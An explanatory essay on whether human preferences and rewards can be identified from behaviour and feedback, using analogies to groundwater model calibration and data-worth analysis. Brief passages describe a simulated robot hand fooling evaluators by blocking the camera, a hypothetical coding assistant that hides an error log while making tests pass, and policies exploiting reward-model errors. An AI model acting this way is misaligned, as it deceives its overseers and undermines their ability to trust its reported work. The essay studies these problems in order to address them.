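Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour can reveal if the analyst assumes nothing about how people choose. They call the process that turns a person's reward into behaviour a planner. It includes all the person's intelligence, biases and mistakes. They also suppose that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help. Their argument has four premises:

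1. Behaviour results from a planner applied to a reward.
2. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two.
3. Some absurd pairs of planner and reward are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than these.

A preference for simplicity would therefore select an absurd pair. A smoker who says that health matters more illustrates the possibilities:

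| Reward | Planner | What an assistant maximizing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Health matters more than smoking | Mostly sensible, but weak against cravings | Help the person quit |
| Nothing matters | Follows a fixed list of actions | Anything at all |
| 1 for doing whatever the person does | Picks the highest immediate reward | Keep everything as it is |
| −1 for doing whatever the person does | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Stop the person from acting as they do |
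| The first reward with its sign reversed | The first planner, applied to the reversed reward | Damage the person's health |

The second premise is easy to prove, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add an earlier result about how much an assistant can lose by not knowing the reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward.

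For the third premise, they measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns a program for any pair into a program for the behaviour. Another short instruction turns that behaviour into one of the absurd pairs, so the programs for these pairs are only slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair. The argument works only with a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair.

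The fourth premise rests on qualitative arguments. A reasonable pair must specify how large each bias is in each situation, whereas the absurd pairs contain no such detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about what counts as irrational, so a reasonable pair must also specify whose judgement it follows.

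### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

The fourth premise is the weakest. A reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, because human behaviour is very complex. If the brain works by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain both. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer. Under a standard simplicity prior, ten extra bits make a pair about a thousand times less probable.

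This reply does not rule out the reversed reward, because a program that minimizes the reversed reward can be as short as one that maximizes the original. To rule it out, the modeller has to assume that people tend to pursue what is good for them, which is a very modest assumption but one that behaviour alone cannot establish.

Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where a preference for simplicity works well. Physicists could also put everything into the laws of nature and leave nothing to the initial conditions. However, physicists can often be content with laws that predict every experiment correctly. All the pairs in the table predict the smoker's behaviour equally well, but the assistant's actions depend on which pair it adopts.

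The smoker's own words are further evidence only if we assume that people usually mean what they say about their goals. Speaking is behaviour too, so a planner that produces insincere statements would also fit. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They note that people often agree about each other's irrationality and must therefore share assumptions of this kind, and they hope that a few shared assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient.

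The argument is therefore strong against inferring values with no assumptions but weaker against ordinary preference learning, because the Bradley–Terry model already assumes that people more often choose the answer with the higher reward. This assumption excludes planner–reward pairs in which every option has the same reward or the planner minimizes the reward. It still allows the pair that rewards whatever the person does, since under that reward the person always picks the best option. The assumption is also false wherever people make systematic mistakes, and their choices alone don't reveal where those mistakes occur.

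Hydrologists would be in the same position if they had to infer both the transmissivity and the law of groundwater flow from the heads. But they can test Darcy's law on a column of sand in a laboratory, where they measure the flow and the heads directly. For models of human choice, the grid world of Knox and colleagues comes closest to such a test, because the researchers knew the task's reward. It is unclear how far the result applies to judgements about medical advice or long computer programs.

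### What evaluators believe they saw

People can also give misleading feedback because they misunderstand what the AI did. In one experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it appeared to be holding the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling what evaluators believe the AI did and treating their approval as approval of that behaviour. The approval then becomes evidence that people value grasping the ball, and the robot is no longer rewarded for just placing its hand in front of the ball.

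In their theory, each behaviour has features of various strengths, and its value to the evaluator is

Σ (strength of feature × reward for feature)

The evaluator's feedback follows the same formula, but with the strengths the evaluator believes are present. If developers know these beliefs, they can solve for the rewards.

Some ambiguity can remain. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes makes a program pass its tests and sometimes also hides an error log. The evaluators notice whether the tests pass but never suspect that a log is hidden. If 1 means that a feature is present and 0 that it is absent, their beliefs about the two features are always (1, 0) or (0, 0), even when the truth is (1, 1). Their feedback determines the reward for passing tests, but any reward for hiding the log fits equally well, so in the terms used for aquifers, that reward lies in the null space.

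Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if this ambiguity disappears. This happens, in particular, when weighted sums of the evaluators' beliefs can produce every combination of features that can really occur. Here, one example in which the evaluators believed that the assistant had hidden the log would be enough.

Nobody has a full list of the features that people use, so an exact belief model is unrealistic. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace it if the broader model is complete and can represent every value function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI model, whose internal features might translate into human ones. The work is theoretical, and its two requirements conflict, because adding features makes the model more likely to cover the evaluators' real concepts but also creates more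 unknown rewards for the feedback to determine.

### Whether there is a true reward

All these methods assume that a true reward exists. The equivalent assumption is safe for an aquifer. The transmissivity of a grid cell is an average that depends somewhat on how modellers define it, but the rock exists independently of any measurement. Two teams with a correct model and enough measurements would arrive at the same transmissivity field.

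A group of people may have no common reward even if every member has one. Suppose half of the annotators score answers A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. Everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

| Comparison | First half | Indifferent half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 88 percent | 50 percent | 69 percent |
| B preferred to C | 88 percent | 50 percent | 69 percent |
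| A preferred to C | 98 percent | 50 percent | 74 percent |

For the whole group, the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 0.8. A single reward function would therefore put the gap between A and C at 1.6 and predict that 83 percent of people prefer A. A developer who compared A and C directly would find a gap of only 1.05, while averaging the A–C gaps within the two halves gives 2. These figures measure slightly different things, and which one a developer gets depends on the pairs in the dataset and the method of averaging.

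This resembles the tutorial model that gave one conductivity to a whole aquifer, and it has a similar remedy. Just as hydrologists can divide the aquifer into zones, developers can fit a separate reward for each group or person. The flow equation then determines how much water passes through the zones together, but no such law determines how much weight each person's reward should have when one language model has to serve them all. That is a question of fairness or politics, which more comparisons cannot answer.

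Even one person may not have a stable reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people changed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and in which question order changed how people assessed their own values. Averaging repeated readings of a well works because the water level does not depend on the order of the readings. If someone gives a higher rating to whichever of honesty and kindness they are asked about first, their average ratings depend on how often the researcher used each order.

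People agree about many things. Almost everyone, for example, would prefer a correct medicine dose to a dangerous one. For such comparisons, treating the reward as a fixed quantity is a good approximation. The approximation is least reliable where annotators disagree or change their minds. In those cases, a precise estimate may reflect the questionnaire as much as the preferences of the people who answered it.

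## Which further data reduce the ambiguity

In the aquifer between two rivers, measuring the inflow to a river can distinguish a recharge of 0.001 and a transmissivity of 100 from 0.002 and 200. Each metre of bank receives 0.5 cubic metres per day with the first pair and 1 with the second. Extra wells cannot distinguish the pairs, because each adds another row (1, −1) to the matrix of coefficients. The inflow depends only on recharge, so it adds the row (1, 0). With both kinds of row, the null space contains only the zero vector.

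The flow measurement must also be accurate enough. Hydrologists often estimate inflow by gauging a river at two places and subtracting. Suppose the river gains water only from this aquifer, along one kilometre of bank. If a small stream grows from 2,000 to 2,500 cubic metres per day, gauging errors of 2 percent make the inflow uncertain by about 13 percent. In a river that carries 100,000 cubic metres per day, the same percentage errors make the inflow uncertain by about 2,800 cubic metres per day, which is several times the inflow.

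### Data-worth analysis

Hydrologists can estimate in advance how much a measurement would narrow a particular forecast. For a linear model, one new measurement reduces the forecast variance by

(yᵀΣx)² / (xᵀΣx + σ²)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters, given the data collected so far. The vector y holds the sensitivity of the forecast to each parameter, x holds the sensitivity of the measurement to each parameter, and σ is the measurement error. The numerator is large when the forecast and the measurement depend on the same uncertain combination of parameters. *A Model Uncertainty Quantification Protocol for Evaluating the Value of Observation Data* (US Geological Survey, 2025) points out that such calculations do not use the measured value. Modellers can therefore compare possible wells before anyone drills them.

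For the two rivers, suppose again that recharge and transmissivity were each uncertain by a factor of 2 at first, and that the modeller already has ten wells accurate to 2 percent:

| New measurement | Reduction in variance, drop caused by pumping | Reduction in variance, head after recharge halves |
|---|---|---|
| An eleventh well, accurate to 2 percent | Less than 0.001 percent | 9 percent |
| Inflow to a river, accurate to 10 percent | 96 percent | Less than 0.01 percent |

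The better measurement for one forecast is nearly worthless for the other. USGS (2011) warned in a fact sheet that a manager who cuts back monitoring based on an old forecast may lose information needed for a new one.

USGS's *TC Chamberlin Modeling Center* gives an example from the Tyler Forks River in Wisconsin, where a proposed mine would have to pump out groundwater. Modellers evaluated several thousand possible well sites to see where new data would improve a forecast of the river's base flow, the part of its flow that comes from groundwater. Measuring water levels at some sites, which formed two clusters, could reduce the forecast uncertainty by more than 50 percent.

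The 2025 protocol applies the method to the Mississippi Alluvial Plain, where the forecast is the average fall in the water table in one heavily pumped area over 50 years. The forecast's calculated standard deviation was 3,368 feet (about a kilometre) before calibration and 0.10 feet (3 centimetres) after. A fall of a kilometre is unrealistic, so the first figure probably comes from applying a linear approximation to very wide parameter ranges. The second depends on the modellers' estimates of the errors in the data and the model.

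The rankings are more useful than these absolute figures. New head measurements were most valuable near the centre of the forecast decline, and better knowledge of recharge would have helped more than better knowledge of any other parameter group. The analysis was less successful at showing which existing wells the monitoring network could do without. It ranked a well just outside the forecast area as the most valuable, which USGS considered suspicious, and almost any single well was redundant because the network had hundreds.

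### Tritium in a one-layer model

The data-worth formula divides a square by a positive number, so a measurement can't have negative worth. This guarantee depends on the model having the right structure. Knowling and colleagues tested what happens when the structure is wrong, using tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that helps hydrologists date groundwater less than about 70 years old.

A study of the Heretaunga Plains in New Zealand compared 52 groundwater ages derived from tritium with 6,167 observations of water levels and 92 of flows. The ages reduced uncertainty in forecasts of summer flow from springs less than past summer flows or the record of changing water levels did. They helped more at a spring high in the catchment, where flow depends strongly on recharge. Much of their information overlapped with the other data, so they reduced uncertainty far more on their own than when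 added to the rest.

In their second case, on the Hauraki Plains, Knowling and colleagues used three models of the same area, with seven, two and one layers, to forecast how much nitrate would reach an estuary over ten years. They calibrated each model with and without 20 tritium measurements. In the seven-layer model, the tritium data narrowed the range of the forecast, as the theory predicts. In the one-layer model, leaving out the tritium data lowered the average forecast by about 40 percent and brought it much closer to that of the seven-layer model.

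Knowling and colleagues attribute the bias to deep flow paths that the one-layer model cannot represent. Those paths affect tritium but matter little for nitrate, which mostly breaks down before it can travel along them. Calibrating the one-layer model to match the tritium data distorted other parameters that the nitrate forecast depended on. A modeller with only the one-layer model could not have detected this. The bias was measured against the seven-layer model, which could also be wrong.

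A river measurement can mislead in the same way. In the example with silt on the riverbeds, the true transmissivity is 200 and the true recharge 0.001. A modeller who does not know about the silt can match both the midpoint head of 1.25 metres and the inflow of 0.5 with a transmissivity of 100. No other values fit, but the model predicts that the planned wells will lower the water table by 0.5 metres instead of the true 0.375.

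### Combining sources of reward data

Combining data sources can reduce ambiguity about rewards, just as combining heads with river inflow does in hydrology. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot, the two together leave less ambiguity than either alone.

Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward when the data come from a single environment. Neither noisy comparisons of whole trajectories nor demonstrations can reveal certain kinds of potential shaping. With unlimited data, demonstrations in the same environment would add nothing to such comparisons, much as an eleventh well adds nothing about transmissivity. They suggest using data from several environments instead.

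### Two experts with different patience

The robot that can reach the exit through the shelf or directly shows how a second environment helps. Under the original reward it earned 10 at the exit, and under the shaped reward it earned 9 at the shelf. The direct route earned 6. Suppose an expert chooses between the routes with some randomness, so that the log-odds equal the difference in discounted value:

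| Expert's discount factor | Chance of the shelf route, original reward | Chance of the shelf route, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| 0.5 | 27 percent | 95 percent |

The patient expert's behaviour fits both rewards, but the impatient expert's fits only one. Let a be the reward for moving to the shelf, b the reward for moving from there to the exit, and c the reward for going directly. If the original reward is correct, the two experts' choices give

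a + 0.9b − c = 3 and a + 0.5b − c = −1

Subtracting gives b = 10, and then a − c = −6. The same number can still be added to both a and c, but this does not change any choice, because every route includes exactly one of those two moves.

Cao and colleagues prove that, in tasks with any finite number of states and actions, the policies of two experts who share a reward determine it up to a single constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough. One expert's policy would determine the reward if the analyst also knew how much the expert valued being in each state. Two experts therefore give two expressions for the same reward, and setting them equal produces one equation for each combination of state and action. The analyst can use these equations to find the state values and, from them, the reward.

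*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a computer can run to check whether two environments differ enough. With S states, the equations have 2S unknowns, and the rank of their coefficient matrix (the number of independent equations) must be 2S − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was the required 35 every time. The matrix contains only discount factors and the probabilities of moving between states, so an analyst can check it before observing any expert, just as a hydrologist can rank proposed wells before drilling.

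Passing the test does not make the estimate precise. Cao and colleagues note that stability depends on the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. In the robot example, an error of 0.1 in each expert's log-odds produces an error in b of about 0.35 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and about 14 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

The analyst must also know the discount factors. If the impatient expert's factor is 0.5 but the analyst assumes 0.6, the estimate of b rises from 10 to 13.3. Another problem is that two real people who differ in patience may also want different things.

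### What no number of experts can reveal

Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward cannot be fully identified, even from many experts acting in many environments, when some part of the environment changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, if a person likes rain but cannot affect the weather, adding a bonus to their reward for every rainy day changes none of their choices.

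They also show that an analyst often does not need the missing part. They simulated an agent on a windy grid with 400 combinations of position and wind direction. Data from four experts who had experienced different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for any other wind pattern, and adding more experts did not help. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot influence the wind, but an agent that could change the weather would need to know how much people value different kinds of weather.

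Narrowing the set of possible rewards can also help. In a model of a firm's investments, productivity changed independently of the firm's decisions, so two experts did not identify the reward. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (output, existing capital and new investment), the same two experts identified it exactly. The assumption works well if the features are right, but they may be wrong, just as the zones chosen to represent an aquifer may be.

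Analysts may also be able to choose the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the learner selects a sequence of environments and observes an optimal policy in each, which adds linear constraints on the reward. Similarly, hydrologists running a pumping test change the conditions in an aquifer and measure how the heads respond.

### Two thresholds as anchors

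Language model developers can ask a different kind of question instead of changing the environment. Comparisons can leave both the zero and the unit of a reward undetermined, so Fang and colleagues add judgements of single answers against two thresholds, or anchors, such as "acceptable" and "excellent".

If an answer's perceived value has mean r and standard deviation s, the share of people who place it above a threshold τ is Φ((r − τ)/s), with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution. Let z1 and z2 be the values at which Φ equals the observed shares for the lower and upper thresholds. Then

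s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s · z1

In this example, the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent" are 0 and 1. If 84 percent of people call an answer acceptable and 50 percent call it excellent, z1 is 1 and z2 is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If only 69 percent call it acceptable and the share calling it excellent stays at 50 percent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, because people disagree more.

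Placing the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent" at 0 and 1 is a convention that sets the scale's zero and unit. The spread relative to the distance between the thresholds is new information, but it is hard to estimate when almost everyone agrees. If 99 out of 100 people call an answer acceptable and 98 call it excellent, the estimated mean is 8.5, and one fewer vote for "excellent" lowers it to 5.2. The method also assumes that "acceptable" means the same for a poem as for medical advice.

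In tests on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed, the method improved both the reward models and the language models trained on them. Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from existing reward models or from language models acting as judges, not from people, and turned a single score for each answer into both labels. If half of all readers loved an answer and half hated it, its anchor labels would not show this. The labels would also carry over any errors in the model that supplied the score. To measure human disagreement directly, developers would need several people to judge the same or similar answers.

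### A comparison that separates accuracy from length

In the example of accuracy and length, where the labels so far show only that the weights add up to 1, one more kind of pair is enough to settle them. Suppose developers add a pair in which the first answer has one more unit of accuracy and one less of length, a difference of (1, −1):

| Weights for accuracy and length | Score gap | Predicted share who prefer the more accurate answer |
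|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 73 percent |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 50 percent |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 27 percent |

If 73 percent prefer the more accurate answer, the weights on accuracy and length must be (1, 0). The singular value for the former null direction rises from 0 to √2. About four votes on this pair are enough to distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1) by two standard errors, compared with about 3,600 for the pair that differed by 2 units of accuracy and 1.9 of length.

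Distinguishing between two similar weightings takes more votes. The longer of the two new answers scores higher unless the weight on accuracy exceeds 0.75. If the true weight is 1, it takes about 80 votes on this pair to show that the weight is above 0.75. Even then, the votes do not show whether people who prefer the longer answer value length itself or treat it as a sign of accuracy because they cannot check the facts.

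*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) states how varied comparisons must be in general. For an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward with k known features, the differences between options must cover all k directions, which takes at least k kinds of pairs. The paper also considers annotators who may call two options incomparable, for example because one car is faster and the other safer. The probability of this response depends on products of the feature differences, so this case requires at least k(k + 1)/2 kinds of pairs, with at least one difference appearing in two sizes.

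With two features, accuracy and length, the minimum number of kinds of pairs rises from two to three. With 1,000 features, it rises from 1,000 to 500,500. The differences in the original pairs, (1, 1) and (2, 2), vary in size but have the same direction.

Some ambiguity remains even if the comparisons meet this condition. With three or more objectives, such as speed, safety and comfort, infinitely many sets of objectives produce the same responses. The comparisons still determine the sum of the objectives, so they are enough to find the policy that maximizes it. They would not be enough for a developer who later wanted to give safety more weight.

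### Choosing the next comparison

Labels cost money, so developers may want to choose which pairs people compare. A simple rule is to pick the pairs whose score gaps are most uncertain. In the data-worth formula, this means choosing the pairs with the largest xᵀΣx and ignoring the numerator, which shows whether the result of the comparison would affect the forecast.

Suppose developers are training a language model to answer medical questions, and the reward also has a weight for rhyme with a standard deviation of 2. The score gap for a pair that differs by one unit of rhyme then has a variance of 4. For the pair that separates accuracy from length, the variance is 0.5 if the accuracy and length weights each had a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and their sum is known. The simple rule of choosing the pair with the largest variance therefore selects the rhyme pair. Ten votes on that pair do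 not reduce the uncertainty about whether the long medical answer or the accurate one should score higher. Ten votes on the pair that separates accuracy from length reduce the variance of the gap between those two medical answers from 2 to about 0.9.

Choosing comparisons by their effect on the policy is closer to data-worth analysis, but both rules need a realistic estimate of uncertainty. Gleave and Irving did not beat random selection, but their ensemble members were probably too similar to show which pairs were uncertain, so their result is only weak evidence against active learning. Villin and colleagues' method is closer to choosing by effect on the policy because it takes into account how sensitive the best policy is to the reward, but its guarantees do not directly apply to a reward model with billions of weights.

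An undeserved bonus of only 0.12 points could explain the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. Developers could test for such a bonus with far fewer votes by asking people to compare answers that differ only in format. If people are actually indifferent to the format, about 1,100 of these votes would be needed to distinguish an even split from the 53–47 split that the bonus implies. Only about 15 percent of randomly chosen pairs of answers would contain exactly one list, so the same evidence would take at least 7,500 votes, and more if the answers also differed in quality.

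Developers would have known to ask about lists only after the policy started writing them. A hydrologist usually knows where the new wells will go and can measure nearby before anyone pumps. For a language model, the most valuable comparisons involve answers that the optimizer has not yet found, so developers may need to alternate between training the policy and asking people to compare its latest answers. Each round can correct the errors that the policy has begun to exploit, but the policy may then exploit other errors in the corrected reward.
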